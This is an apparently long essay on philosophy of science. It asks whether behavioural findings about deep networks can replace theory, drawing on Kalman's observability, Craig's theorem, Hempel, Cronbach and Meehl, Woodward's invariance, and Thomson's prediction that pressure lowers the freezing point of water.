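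Friedland gives a textbook example in *Controllability and Observability* with four internal variables, one in each group. The system's transfer function is 1/(s+1), the same as that of the slow element alone. Someone testing the system from outside would have no reason to suspect that the other three variables exist.

Kalman's example is an electrical circuit with two branches, one containing a coil and the other a capacitor. Under a steady voltage, the current through the coil builds up gradually while the current into the capacitor dies away. With the right component values, the two changes cancel exactly. In the version Kalman analyses, the total current equals the applied voltage at every moment, provided the circuit starts at rest. From outside, the circuit behaves like a one-ohm resistor, although it contains two components that store energy.

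A transfer function describes a linear system fully only if the system has no hidden parts. If a disturbance makes some hidden quantity grow without limit, the output will look normal until something overheats or breaks. Gilbert (1963), in *Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems*, blamed some inaccurate stability analyses on engineers' failure to account for all the ways a system can respond. Kalman found that when a system's properties change over time, a stable system and an unstable one can even have the same response to every pulse.

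It is less clear how far these results apply to deep networks, because nearly all of them are nonlinear. Kalman wrote in 1963 that nothing was known about nonlinear problems of this type. But Moore's theorem doesn't require linearity, and the example with the weight v shows that there are facts about a network's inside that no behavioural test can reveal. Rescaling v may be harmless, since it hardly changes how anyone would describe the computation. The difference between series and parallel matters more because it determines what happens when a part fails.

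### What behaviour does reveal

People can infer a good deal about the inside of a system from its behaviour if they add some assumptions. *Gears vs Behavior* gives the example of a gearbox that might contain a flywheel, a heavy wheel that keeps turning after the crank stops. With a flywheel, the output wheel's rotation would depend on the crank's earlier motion as well as its current motion. If the data show no such dependence, Wentworth concludes that the box probably has no flywheel, or only one that is small or barely connected to the output.

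Ashby approached the same inference from the other direction. He imagined two observers of a machine, only one of whom can see a part called Z. The observer who sees Z can predict the machine from its present state. The other has to keep track of earlier inputs, because these determined what Z is doing now, so he says the machine has a memory. A dependence on the past is therefore evidence of a part the observer can't see. It may not reveal what sort of part, since a flywheel, a spring and a charged capacitor can all carry the effects of earlier inputs forward.

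The argument against a flywheel assumes that effects inside the box don't cancel exactly, and Kalman's circuit shows how that assumption can fail. Its coil and capacitor both carry effects of the past, and neither is small or disconnected, yet the current depends only on the present voltage because the two effects cancel. This requires a precise match between the components, so it would be an odd coincidence in a box that nobody designed to deceive. People who infer causes from data usually have to assume that no such cancellation has occurred.

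With that assumption, statistical patterns can rule out some causal structures. For example, suppose a box has three flickering lamps, A, B and C. If A influences C only through B, then A and C will tend to vary together. But among the moments when B is lit, knowing whether A is lit doesn't help predict C. Statisticians call this *conditional independence*.

Suppose instead that A and C flicker independently and B is lit exactly when at least one of them is. A and C are unrelated over the whole record, but they are related among the moments when B is lit, because if A is dark then C must be lit. So an observer who only watches the lamps can distinguish this arrangement from the chain, assuming that nothing unseen influences more than one lamp. But the observer can't tell whether the chain runs from A to C or from C to A, or whether B drives both of the others, because all three arrangements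 give the same pattern of independence. Wentworth describes causal models as the largest class of statistical models he knows of that yield information about internal gears.

People can infer more about an object's inside from its behaviour if they already know a lot about that kind of object. In the nineteenth century the Swiss astronomer Rudolf Wolf rolled a pair of dice 20,000 times and recorded every result. The dice were slightly but unmistakably biased. That many rolls determine the frequency of each face to within about half a percentage point, but the six frequencies alone don't describe the physical die.

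In 1979 the physicist Edwin Jaynes used the same rolls to work out what was wrong with the dice. As Wentworth tells the story, Jaynes relied on three facts or guesses about how people make dice. A die is roughly a cube, with 1 opposite 6, 2 opposite 5 and 3 opposite 4. The maker hollows out the spots, so a face with more spots has slightly less material near it. The last cut is probably the hardest to get exactly right, which would leave one dimension slightly different from the other two.

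Each imperfection in a die should leave its own pattern in the results. The material missing from the spots makes the 6 side lighter, so the 6 should come up more often than the 1 opposite. An error in one dimension should affect both opposite faces in the same way, because a die that is too long in one direction lands less often on either end. Jaynes found both patterns. For the white die, the spots and an error in the distance between the 3 and the 4 explained all the bias in the data.

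This is a gears-level conclusion, and anyone who found Wolf's die could check it with calipers. But it depends heavily on what Jaynes assumed. A small weight hidden near the 1 would also make the 6 come up more often, and no one could tell from the rolls alone whether the weight or the spots were responsible. Jaynes could ignore this possibility only because dice don't normally contain hidden weights. Wentworth also notes that the model is incomplete, since it doesn't predict the die's exact dimensions.

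### Which further evidence helps

The limits on adding more of the same data follow from the ordinary rule for revising probabilities. To compare two hypotheses, multiply the odds between them by the ratio of the probabilities they give to the data:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the data if series ÷ probability of the data if parallel)

Intact series and parallel boxes always respond the same way, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. Someone who starts out thinking that series is three times as likely as parallel will still think so after a million pulses, even though she will by then be very sure of the response curve.

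Disconnecting the fast element distinguishes the series hypothesis from the parallel one because the two then predict different numbers. The experiment still records only behaviour, but it adds an input, the switch that disconnects the element. Ashby treats a change in the choice of inputs and outputs as defining a new box, and the series and parallel versions of this new box are not equivalent.

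Side information can help where a particular intervention doesn't. The overall response of the series box is the same whichever element comes first, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Disconnecting one element gives zero output in either order. But a single reading between the elements, one second after a pulse, would be 0.368 if the slow element comes first and 0.135 if the fast one does.

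Restricting the hypotheses in advance can be just as effective, as the limit of ten states was for the box with the lamp and knowledge of manufacturing was for the dice. But the conclusion is then only as reliable as the restriction. If the box has a thousand states, we can't draw the same conclusion from nine presses.

We can also learn about the inside of a system by testing its parts as black boxes. Ashby observed that if someone studies several boxes separately until their behaviour is fully known, and then connects them in a known way, the behaviour of the whole is predictable. An engineer who has tested the slow and fast elements on her workbench and can see the wiring knows what will happen if one comes loose, even without a theory of what is inside each element.

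The variety of evidence about deep networks matters more than its quantity. Another hundred measurements of test error under the usual training conditions would make the known error curve more precise, but they could not distinguish between trained networks that behave alike and compute differently. A smaller number of experiments that remove components, alter the training data or measure activations could rule out explanations that fit all the earlier measurements.

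A reasonable reply is that a good enough predictor doesn't need to identify the internals. Solomonoff induction, the idealised procedure mentioned earlier, can predict the output of an intact box without determining whether it is wired in series or parallel, because both arrangements give the same predictions. An engineer who cares only about the output can leave the question open if nobody will ever disconnect anything.

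But the reply holds only under Wentworth's proviso that data are abundant and neither the inputs nor the system changes. The Phillips curve, a long-standing relationship between inflation and unemployment, broke down after central banks changed their policies. Similarly, even an ideal predictor could not tell which of the two layouts a box had if its data came only from intact boxes. It would have to rely on the odds it gave each layout at the start. If those odds were even, its average prediction for a box with the fast element disconnected would be 0.184 after one second, when the true value is either 0 or 0.368.

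## The logical argument that theory can be dispensed with

An engineer who only needs a box's output can ignore its wiring. In the 1940s and 1950s, psychologists and philosophers asked whether science as a whole could similarly ignore what it can't observe. If the purpose of a theory is to connect some observations to others, perhaps scientists could state those connections directly. Hempel (1958), in *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, formalized this argument and then rejected it. If the argument worked, a good enough collection of findings about deep networks would lose nothing by lacking a theory.

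### Hempel's dilemma

Hempel divided the vocabulary of a science into *observational terms*, which people can apply by looking or by reading an instrument, and *theoretical terms*, such as "electron" or "magnetic field", which purport to refer to things nobody observes directly. He admitted that the boundary is vague but thought his questions didn't depend on exactly where it lies.

Hempel's first example is the rule that wood floats on water and iron sinks. Some heavy woods sink, and a hollow iron sphere can float. A better rule uses specific gravity, which is weight divided by volume. A solid floats on a liquid if its specific gravity is lower than the liquid's. This rule handles the exceptions and covers every solid and liquid. Hempel counted specific gravity as a theoretical term for the sake of illustration, but anyone can state the same rule without the term by comparing the solid's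 weight divided by its volume with the liquid's.

The psychologists Clark Hull and B. F. Skinner had raised a similar doubt about inner states such as drives. Skinner described a chain of three links: an event the experimenter controls, a state inside the animal, and the animal's behaviour. If the event determines the inner state and the inner state determines the behaviour, then the event determines the behaviour. A psychologist could therefore study how the behaviour depends on the event without studying the inner state.

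Hempel put the general argument as a dilemma:

1. If the terms and principles of a theory serve their purpose, which is to establish definite connections among observations, they are unnecessary, because laws that link the observations directly would do the same work.
2. If they don't serve their purpose, they are certainly unnecessary.
3. Either they serve their purpose or they don't.
4. So the terms and principles of any theory are unnecessary.

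Only the first premise can be seriously doubted. It clearly holds for specific gravity, which is shorthand for a calculation with observable quantities, but most theoretical terms have no such definition. A chemist may know several signs that a substance is present, but no set of observations that is equivalent to its presence. The premise needs a proof that covers these terms too, and in 1953 the logician William Craig published a theorem that seems to provide one.

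### Craig's theorem

Consider a toy theory of steel bars in which "magnetised" is the only unobserved term:

- Every bar that someone has stroked with a lodestone is magnetised.
- Every magnetised bar attracts iron filings.
- Every magnetised bar points north when it hangs from a thread.

Removing the term leaves two rules: stroked bars attract filings, and stroked bars point north. These have the same observational consequences as the original three statements. If a collection of bars obeys the two rules, and we call the stroked bars, and no others, "magnetised", then all three original statements are true of the collection. The theory therefore can't exclude any pattern of observations that the two rules permit.

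Hempel showed that a similar result holds for every theory. If a theory and observation A together imply observation B, then the theory alone implies the sentence "if A, then B", which contains no theoretical terms. Together, the theory's observational consequences therefore support every deduction from one observation to another that the theory supports.

That set is infinite, so people usually specify it by choosing some of its sentences as axioms and deriving the others from them. Checking a derivation requires knowing which sentences are axioms, so logicians look for a *recursive* set of axioms, one for which a mechanical procedure can decide, in a finite number of steps, whether any given sentence belongs to it. A theory with such a set is *recursively axiomatised*.

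A computer can list a theory's observational consequences by deriving its theorems one after another and discarding those that contain theoretical terms. But being able to list the consequences doesn't guarantee a way to decide whether a given sentence is one of them, because a sentence missing from the first million entries might be the next one.

Ketland's *Craig's Theorem* gives a short version of the proof, which builds each sentence's position in the list into the sentence itself. The first sentence stays as it is, the second is written twice, joined by "and", the third is written three times, and so on. Repeating a sentence doesn't change what follows from it, so the new sentences have the same consequences as the old ones.

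Suppose the list for the steel bars begins with "stroked bars attract filings", followed by "stroked bars point north". To check whether "stroked bars point north and stroked bars point north" is an axiom, someone counts two copies, runs the list to the second entry and finds a match, so it is an axiom. A single copy follows from this axiom but is not one itself, because the first entry on the list is a different sentence. The check always ends, because the number of copies determines how far to run the list.

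The theorem's conditions are mild, and the line between the two vocabularies can fall almost anywhere. Ketland notes that philosophers could use the same method to remove mathematics from physics, or mental states from psychology. An engineer could treat everything inside a gearbox as theoretical. If she had a gears-level model precise enough to write down as axioms, the theorem would give her another set of axioms that mentioned only the crank and the wheel, and from which she could deduce exactly the same statements about them.

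### What the replacement loses

Hempel accepted the theorem but thought scientists would be unwise to use it. Craig's method produces infinitely many axioms even for the steel bars, where two rules are enough. Craig himself conceded that the axioms "fail to simplify or to provide genuine insight".

Sometimes no finite set of observational axioms captures all of a theory's observational consequences. Take a theory of events that treats "earlier than" as its only theoretical term. No event is earlier than itself. If A is earlier than B, and B is earlier than C, then A is earlier than C. Every event is earlier than some other event. These three statements imply that there are infinitely many events. Without "earlier than", all that remains is an endless list: there are at least two events, at least three, and so on. No finite part of the list implies the rest.

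Extra terms can also turn an endless list back into a short theory. According to *finite axiomatisation*, a message on a mailing list for logicians, Stephen Kleene published a result in 1952 that covers almost any theory whose theorems a computer can list. After new terms are added, all the theorems can be derived from a finite number of axioms.

An *instrumentalist*, who regards theories as tools for predicting observations, can reply that none of this gives a reason to believe in unobserved things. Hempel described one such view, in which theoretical terms are meaningless marks that help people calculate. An instrumentalist can consistently keep using the short theory for convenience, but this weakens the original conclusion that theory can be dispensed with. People with limited time need the short theory, and can do without it only if they never have to use its replacement.

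An older method, due to Frank Ramsey, keeps the number of axioms small. It replaces each theoretical term with the words "some property". The theory of the steel bars then becomes the statement that there is some property that all stroked bars have, and that everything with this property attracts filings and points north. This statement has the same observational consequences as the original theory. Hempel objected that it still asserts that an unobserved property exists, only without naming it.

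Ketland also reports the complaint that Craig's system depends on the theory it replaces, because someone has to derive theorems from the original theory to find out what the axioms are. The instrumentalist can reply that the theory is like scaffolding, which builders take down when the house is finished, and that how people arrived at a prediction doesn't affect whether it is correct.

That reply works only for someone who already has a theory. The list that Craig's method extracts from a gears-level model can include a correct sentence about the switch nobody has thrown, whereas a list of past measurements can't. The theorem shows how to get from a theory to its observational content, but people who collect findings about deep networks have only the observations.

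Hempel's most original objection concerns induction, inference that makes a conclusion probable without guaranteeing it. In a simplified theory, white phosphorus has five signs: it smells of garlic, burns the skin, and dissolves in turpentine, in vegetable oils and in ether. Other substances show some of these signs but not all. In the theory, white phosphorus also has an ignition temperature of 30°C, and anything with this ignition temperature bursts into flame in air above 30°C. Hempel treats "white phosphorus" and "has an ignition temperature of 30°C" as theoretical terms.

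The theory gives consequences of being white phosphorus, but no observation that guarantees its presence. It is therefore compatible with any observations, since there might be no white phosphorus in the world. Craig's method applied to it yields only logical truths, such as that whatever smells of garlic smells of garlic. Yet a chemist who found all five signs in one lump would conclude that it was probably white phosphorus and keep it out of warm air, expecting it to catch fire. The theory supports that prediction, but the logical truths that replace it don't.

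Replacing the theory loses a similar inference in the steel bar example. If someone digs up an old bar that attracts filings, the original theory gives a reason to think that the bar is magnetised and will point north. The two replacement rules don't, because they apply only to bars known to have been stroked.

The instrumentalist has a good answer here, and it comes from Hempel's own footnotes. Following the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, Hempel allowed that people can sometimes predict a new case directly from a sample of old ones, without using a law. If a large number of lumps with the five signs have burst into flame in warm air, the next one probably will too. Craig's system can't make this prediction because it keeps a theory's implications but leaves out the records that led people to believe the theory, which a collection of findings would include.

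The answer is weaker when the records are scattered. Suppose some chemists identified their lumps by smell and by solubility in ether, and saw them burn when warmed. Others tested theirs with vegetable oil and noticed skin burns, but never warmed them. If both groups had white phosphorus, the first group's results apply to the second group's lumps. Someone who refuses to use the term "white phosphorus" needs another reason to treat the two sets of lumps as alike, and no lump in the records was tested in both ways.

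Hempel concluded that the dilemma falsely assumes that theories exist only to support deductions among observations. Scientists also want theories to support induction, to be economical and to suggest new research. According to Wikipedia's *Craig's theorem*, another reply is that prediction isn't the only aim of science, since we also want to talk about things such as viruses and elementary particles. An engineer about to examine a network's internals shares that aim, though an instrumentalist may not.

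Dividing vocabulary into observational and theoretical terms also does not reliably separate what can be observed from what cannot. Ketland gives the example of "red", which looks like an observational term but also applies to red blood cells, which are too small to see. The sentence "there are at least a trillion events" contains no theoretical term, yet nobody could confirm it by looking. Hempel came to share some of these doubts. Lutz recounts in *On Hempel on Hempel* that about a decade later Hempel told audiences the picture of theories behind his essay was misleading in several respects, though "not strictly untenable".

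### Laws that form a network

The instrumentalist could also replace "white phosphorus" with a pattern among observations, by saying that things with most of the signs tend to have the rest. A set of these patterns begins to resemble a theory. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) went further and defined a theory as an interlocking system of laws, which they called a *nomological network*.

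A psychologist who designs a test of anxiety has no perfect measure of anxiety to compare it with. Cronbach and Meehl proposed to judge the test by how well it fits into a network of laws. These laws may relate observable quantities to one another, observable quantities to unobserved *constructs* such as anxiety, or constructs to one another. At least some of the laws have to involve observable quantities. On this view, explaining what anxiety is means stating the laws in which it occurs.

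In their illustration, students' scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam, at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense they are, and at 0.55 with how badly they think after painful electric shocks. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 is none.) The scores have almost no correlation with social class or career plans, which counts against the rival idea that the test measures academic ambition.

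The test score these findings share connects them only loosely. Given the correlations of 0.50 and 0.55, the correlation between sweating and the effect of shocks could be anything from about −0.45 to almost 1.

Now suppose the four measures have only one thing in common, a trait of proneness to anxiety. In the simplest statistical model of this kind, the correlation between any two measures is the product of their correlations with the trait. If the test's correlation with the trait is 0.8, the correlation for sweating must be 0.50 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625, and for the effect of shocks 0.55 ÷ 0.8 = 0.6875. The correlation between sweating and the effect of shocks should then be 0.625 × 0.6875, or about 0.43.

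Nobody can observe the trait, so the figure of 0.8 is a guess. But the trait drops out of the following equation, in which r is the correlation between two measures:

r(test, sweating) × r(tenseness, shocks) = r(test, tenseness) × r(sweating, shocks)

Each side contains every measure's correlation with the trait exactly once, so the two sides must be equal. If the psychologist finds a correlation of 0.39 between tenseness and the effect of shocks, the correlation between sweating and the effect of shocks should be 0.50 × 0.39 ÷ 0.45 = 0.43, whatever the test's correlation with the trait is.

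The equation is the kind of observational consequence that Craig's method would list for a theory with an unobserved term. A psychologist could test it without believing in the trait. But the equation doesn't have to hold for the four measures, and someone who had only the original correlations would have little reason to expect it to. The idea of a common trait provides that reason. It also suggests where to look if the equation fails. For example, the correlation between sweating and the effect of shocks might turn out to be 0.60 because both also depend on how strongly a student's body reacts to stress.

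Cronbach and Meehl caution that a failed prediction doesn't show which part of the network is wrong. The test might not measure anxiety, the theory of anxiety might be mistaken, or the experiment might have been flawed. A well-supported network narrows these possibilities, because its other laws limit how far a psychologist can plausibly change any one of them.

Cronbach and Meehl also allow for networks with no unobserved constructs, which they call "inductive summaries". A psychologist might find that scores for vocabulary, arithmetic, general knowledge and spotting similarities correlate with one another but hardly at all with reaction time. Listing the four tests makes no claim about a fifth. But if the psychologist describes what they share as skill with words, the description implies that other verbal tests will belong to the group and non-verbal ones won't. In Cronbach and Meehl's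 example, a puzzle with coloured blocks, which the examiner explains only in mime, then turns out to belong too. The psychologist has to reconsider what the tests have in common, even though nobody has made any claim about the brain.

A well-connected evidence set would be a network of this kind. Even psychologists don't always build one. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that researchers often use the term "construct validity" but seldom follow the advice to measure it with a nomological network.

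### Explanation as unification

If a network of regularities can count as a theory, it might also explain something. Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, argued that science gives us understanding by reducing the number of independent facts we must accept without explanation. The ideal gas law does this by combining the older laws about pressure, volume and temperature. The theory that gases consist of moving particles reduces the number further, because it also accounts for how fast gases mix and how much heat they absorb.

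The independent facts in a theory are hard to count, since anyone can join two laws with "and" and call the result one law. Friedman tried to count only laws that people could accept on separate grounds. Philip Kitcher criticised this method and in 1981 proposed counting patterns of argument instead. On Kitcher's version, a theory explains well if scientists can derive many conclusions by reusing a few patterns. Shaffer (2020) reports Kitcher's remark that a version of this idea already lay behind Hempel's official account of explanation. That would explain why Hempel disliked Craig's system, which keeps every observational conclusion but loses the economy of deriving them from a few patterns.

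Unification doesn't require any claim about internals, as the gas law shows. If dozens of findings about how networks train followed from two or three general relationships, those relationships would explain the findings in Friedman's sense, even if nobody knew what the weights were doing. Machamer and colleagues would disagree, since the relationships describe no mechanism. Other philosophers would first ask whether the relationships still hold when someone intervenes. But even a critic of Friedman's view could accept that someone who knew the relationships would have fewer separate facts to remember and could recover a forgotten finding from the others.

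### When a summary becomes a theory

Under Cronbach and Meehl's definition, a set of linked laws is already a theory, so whether it can replace one depends partly on how the word is used. An earlier paper, MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948), draws a more useful distinction between *intervening variables*, which only summarise empirical laws, and *hypothetical constructs*, which refer to unobserved things or processes. An electron is a hypothetical construct, whereas electrical resistance is an intervening variable, because giving a wire's resistance just means saying how much current a given voltage will produce.

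Hull's "habit strength" shows how the two can look alike. He calculated it from four measurable features of an animal's training: the number, size and delay of the rewards, and the timing of the signal relative to the response. MacCorquodale and Meehl observed that a theorist could group the four parts of his formula in 15 equivalent ways and give the groups different names. Asking whether habit strength exists therefore amounts to asking whether the formula fits the data. If someone adds that habit strength is a state of the animal's nerves, the theory could be false even if the formula fits perfectly.

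This is almost exactly the criterion Wentworth proposed for gears-level models in 2019. It gives a practical way to classify a set of findings about deep networks. Suppose every regularity in the set is true, including the untested ones. If everything else in the set must then be true, the set is a summary, however tightly its parts are connected. If something else could still be false, the set makes a claim that goes beyond the regularities, and people need to ask what evidence supports it.

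A claim about a system's internals is useful only if it connects regularities that would otherwise be separate, or leads to new ones. Hempel built a mock theory by taking some true generalisations about learning, adding unrelated axioms from geometry, and stipulating that if the axioms are true then so are the generalisations. The theory implies all the generalisations but is useless, much like the claim that the middle gear is made of brass.

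The history of temperature, as Cronbach and Meehl tell it, includes both kinds of progress. People first noticed that some things feel hotter than others. They then found that a column of mercury rises with felt warmth, that observers agree more about the mercury than about the feeling, and that melting points and gas pressures follow more regular laws when temperature is measured with a thermometer. At this stage, temperature was part of a network of observable regularities, which was already reliable enough to overrule the sense of touch. The theory of moving particles came later and explained why mercury expands when it gets hotter. It also included claims that could have been false even if every thermometer reading had been the same.

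Theorists don't always notice when they pass from one stage to the next. MacCorquodale and Meehl's example is Freud's "libido", which can start as a general name for a set of sexual needs. Later in the discussion it is described as a fluid that flows, gets dammed up and returns to earlier channels, although the nervous system has no pipes that could carry it.

The term "inductive bias" carries a similar risk. If it only names what training tends to produce, a researcher who says that a network generalises well *because* of its bias towards simple solutions may only be restating results. If she means that some process in training steers the weights towards such solutions, she is making a claim about the inside of the system, which test scores alone can't establish.

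## Regularities that hold up under intervention

A summary of past results can help someone change a system even if it describes nothing inside, but many reliable regularities don't help with this. A falling barometer is good evidence that a storm is coming, but holding up the needle won't prevent the storm. *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (2000), by the philosopher James Woodward, bases an account of explanation on the difference between these two kinds of regularity, and his book *Making Things Happen* (2003) develops the account at length.

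### Woodward's two definitions

In Woodward's version of the example, atmospheric pressure causes both the barometer reading and the storms, and nothing else does. An experimenter who doesn't know this wants to find out whether the reading causes storms. She sets the dial directly, because changing the air pressure would also affect the storms. She uses a random number generator to choose a high or low reading, then drives a nail through the dial to hold it there. The correlation between the reading and the storms disappears.

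Driving in the nail is an *intervention*. Suppose someone claims that changes in X produce changes in Y. By Woodward's definition, a process is an intervention on X for the purpose of testing this claim if it meets four conditions:

1. It changes the value of X, and nothing else is responsible for that change.
2. According to the claim, Y should then take a different value.
3. It changes Y, if at all, only through X. It doesn't act directly on Y or on Y's other causes, and it doesn't alter how those causes affect Y.
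4. It isn't correlated with other causes of Y.

Steps on the route from the intervention through X to Y don't count as "other causes". If a drug cures patients by killing bacteria, it doesn't matter that the treated patients have fewer bacteria. But if patients know they are getting the drug and hope alone makes them better, the treatment affects recovery by a second route and breaks the third condition. Giving the drug mainly to healthier patients breaks the fourth. A natural process can meet all four conditions without any human involvement.

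The definition uses causal language, so it can't explain causation to someone who doesn't already have the concept. Woodward accepts this but denies that the definition is viciously circular. To judge whether the nail is a proper intervention, the experimenter has to know what else the nail affects, but not whether the reading causes storms.

A generalisation is *invariant*, in Woodward's sense, if it would continue to hold under at least some interventions on the quantities it relates. Holding under other changes isn't enough. In his example, all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on 8 January 1999 were dimes. That would still have been true if Mars had been elsewhere in the sky, but not if someone had put a penny in the pocket.

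For Woodward, a generalisation explains an outcome if it is invariant and can be used to answer "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions, about how the outcome would have changed if someone had changed the conditions. For the gas discussed earlier, heated to 360 kelvin in a rigid container, the ideal gas law gives a final pressure of 120 kilopascals. It also shows that the pressure would have been 110 kilopascals if the gas had been heated to only 330 kelvin, and 60 kilopascals at 360 kelvin if the container had been twice the size.

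This standard differs from Hempel's. In his best-known account, scientists explain an event by deducing it from a law and the initial conditions. Woodward borrows a counterexample from the philosopher Wesley Salmon. No man who regularly takes birth control pills gets pregnant, and Mr Jones takes them, so Mr Jones doesn't get pregnant. The deduction is valid, but the pills explain nothing, because he wouldn't get pregnant without them either.

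Neither definition mentions what is inside a system. The gas law is a black-box model under Wentworth's criterion, but it counts as an explanation of the rise in pressure under Woodward's. Findings about deep networks could therefore explain some of their behaviour without a theory of the mechanism, provided the findings still hold under intervention.

### Shallow and deep regularities

Invariance also comes in degrees. Woodward quotes a 1944 example from the economist Trygve Haavelmo. Someone tests a car on a flat, dry road and finds an accurate relationship between the position of the gas pedal and the car's top speed. This may be all a driver needs. But the relationship doesn't explain how the car works, and it holds only because many other relationships hold at the same time. Haavelmo warned that it might break down whenever some working part changed.

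Woodward counts the gas pedal's position as a real but shallow explanation of a car's speed. Pressing the pedal does change the speed, but a hill, a headwind or clean spark plugs would alter the relationship between the two. The engineering principles behind the car hold under all these changes and many more, so we can use them to work out what would happen in more situations.

Gases provide a numerical example. The van der Waals equation, for one mole of gas, is

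(P + a/V²)(V − b) = RT

The constants a and b, which differ from gas to gas, allow for the attraction between molecules and the space they take up, but an experimenter can fit both to measurements. The van der Waals equation works wherever the ideal gas law does, and also under some conditions where that law fails. For a mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre container, the two give almost the same pressure. In half a litre, the ideal gas law gives about 50 bar (a bar is roughly atmospheric pressure) and the van der Waals equation about 40, which is much closer to the true pressure.

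Many pairs of regularities can't be ranked like this, because each survives some changes that the other doesn't. Woodward thinks every science then gives priority to certain kinds of change, and learns from experience which ones. Physicists expect a fundamental law to hold in every place and at every time. *Evidence Sets* gives priority to growth in network size.

### Understanding without calculation

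Stein and Raidl think developers need to be able to foresee consequences without exact calculation. According to de Regt and Dieks (2005), in *A contextual approach to scientific understanding*, the same ability makes a theory intelligible to scientists. Whether scientists have this ability depends on the context, including their skills, so a theory may be intelligible to one generation but not to another.

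Anyone familiar with the gas law knows immediately that a sealed can in a fire is dangerous. A table of ten thousand pressure readings might contain the same answer, but few people could see it there. By this standard, an experienced developer who can tell roughly how a change will affect training has some understanding of networks, and an evidence set might help a newcomer develop that understanding.

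De Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, adds that the theory need not be true, because scientists can gain understanding from idealised or even fictional models. This seems right about how scientists work, but it means that a person can see the consequences of a regularity at a glance and still be wrong about what will happen when someone acts on it.

### From steam to ice

The best case for linked regularities is James Thomson's prediction that pressure lowers the freezing point of water. In *Theoretical Considerations on the Effect of Pressure in Lowering the Freezing Point* (1849), he deduced the effect and calculated its size before anyone had observed it, without any theory of molecules.

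He started from Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines, in which heat can do work only by passing from a hotter body to a colder one, and moving heat between two bodies at the same temperature requires no work. Thomson's brother William, a physicist, had noticed an odd consequence of this theory, which was that one should be able to freeze water at 0°C with no net work by moving its heat into a lake also at 0°C.

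But water expands when it freezes. If the water is in a cylinder, the ice will push out the piston and do work. Someone could then melt the ice in the lake and start again, getting unlimited work from nothing. James Thomson concluded that water under pressure must freeze at a lower temperature, because he saw no other way to avoid this absurdity. The heat then has to come out of something colder than the lake, and extracting it takes as much work as the expanding ice does.

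To calculate the size of the effect, he imagined an engine that runs on ice:

1. The cylinder stands in a lake at 0°C. An operator pushes in the piston, and ice melts until there is one cubic foot of water. The same water took up 1.087 cubic feet as ice, so the volume shrinks by 0.087 cubic feet.
2. The operator insulates the cylinder and pushes a little further, until the pressure has risen by p. The temperature falls to the new freezing point, t degrees below zero.
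3. The cylinder stands in a second lake at this lower temperature. The water freezes, gives up its heat and pushes the piston out against the higher pressure.
4. The operator insulates the cylinder again and returns the piston to where it started.

The piston moves out against a pressure that is higher by p than when it moved in, so each cycle delivers 0.087 × p foot-pounds of work. In Carnot's theory, an ideal engine gets the same work from the same heat and the same two temperatures, whatever substance it uses. Thomson could therefore take the figure he needed from measurements of steam. Each unit of heat yields 4.97 foot-pounds for every degree it falls near the freezing point, and melting a cubic foot of water's worth of ice takes 4,925 units. The two expressions for the work must be equal:

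4,925 × 4.97 × t = 0.087 × p

One atmosphere is 2,120 pounds per square foot, so t is 0.0075°C.

The modern version of the argument gives a general formula:

dT/dP = T × ΔV ÷ L

Here dT/dP is the change in melting temperature per unit of pressure, T is the melting temperature in kelvin, ΔV is the change in volume when a kilogram melts, and L is the heat needed to melt it. For ice, T is 273.15 kelvin, L is about 334,000 joules, and ΔV is −0.0000907 cubic metres, which is negative because water takes up less room than ice. The result is −7.4 × 10⁻⁸ kelvin per pascal, or about −0.0075 kelvin per atmosphere. Thomson's figure agrees with this partly by luck, because his values for the expansion and for the work per unit of heat were both 3 or 4% too low, and the errors nearly cancel.

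The effect was so small that James Thomson didn't try to measure it, but his brother did. William Thomson (1850), in *The effect of pressure in lowering the freezing-point of water experimentally demonstrated*, describes a thermometer filled with ether, which expands much more than mercury. He placed the thermometer in a strong glass vessel full of ice and water and forced in a piston with a screw. The column of ether fell rapidly when he applied pressure and rose again when he released it.

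| Added pressure (atmospheres) | Predicted fall (°F) | Observed fall (°F) |
|---|---|---|
| 8.1 | 0.109 | 0.106 |
| 16.8 | 0.227 | 0.232 |

Thomson was surprised by the agreement and attributed it partly to chance, because his measurements of pressure and temperature were rough, but the direction of the effect was beyond doubt. He had sealed the thermometer inside a glass tube, since pressure on the bulb would have squeezed the ether and changed the reading even at a constant temperature. In Woodward's terms, the tube blocked a second causal route from the pressure to the reading.

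William Thomson had written to Michael Faraday about his first successful trial on 10 January. Two days later Faraday replied and asked what would happen with a substance that contracts when it solidifies. Anyone who understands the argument can tell without calculation that pressure should raise the freezing point, because the volume change has the opposite sign. Thomson's published paper predicts this. By 1880 the effect for water was so well established that Dewar's *On the Lowering of the Freezing-Point of Water by Pressure* (1880) proposed using it to check a pressure gauge.

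The prediction held despite a mistake about the nature of heat. James Thomson assumed, as almost everyone then did, that an engine gives out all the heat it takes in, when in fact it converts some of that heat into work. Within a few years his brother had adopted the view that heat is a kind of motion, in *On the Dynamical Theory of Heat* (1852). The mistake made almost no difference to the prediction, because with one extra atmosphere of pressure the ice engine converts less than one part in 30,000 of its heat into work.

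Not every large collection of findings can do this. Thomson had measurements of steam, ice and water, but he also had Carnot's principle, which connected them exactly. Without it, he could not have inferred anything about ice from his measurements of steam. Findings about deep networks would need similarly strict connections to support similarly precise predictions.

The figure of 0.0075 is also less invariant than the formula. Above about 2,000 atmospheres, water freezes into a different kind of ice that is denser than the liquid, and further pressure raises the freezing point. The formula still works if someone measures the new volume change and latent heat. But it can't predict the new kind of ice, because it doesn't describe how water molecules fit together.

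### When people respond to the policy

The Phillips curve is the standard example of a regularity that failed when people acted on it. *Gears vs Behavior* recounts how the economist A. W. Phillips examined almost a century of data and found that unemployment was low when inflation was high, and vice versa. This seemed to imply that a government could keep unemployment low permanently by keeping inflation high.

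In the 1970s, inflation and unemployment were both high for several years (stagflation), which contradicted the Phillips curve. Central banks had pursued more inflation, and people had begun to expect it. In his 1976 critique, Robert Lucas argued against using simple statistical relationships to choose policies. He complained that the idea of using inflation to create permanent prosperity had gone from "obvious fallacy to cornerstone of the theory of economic policy".

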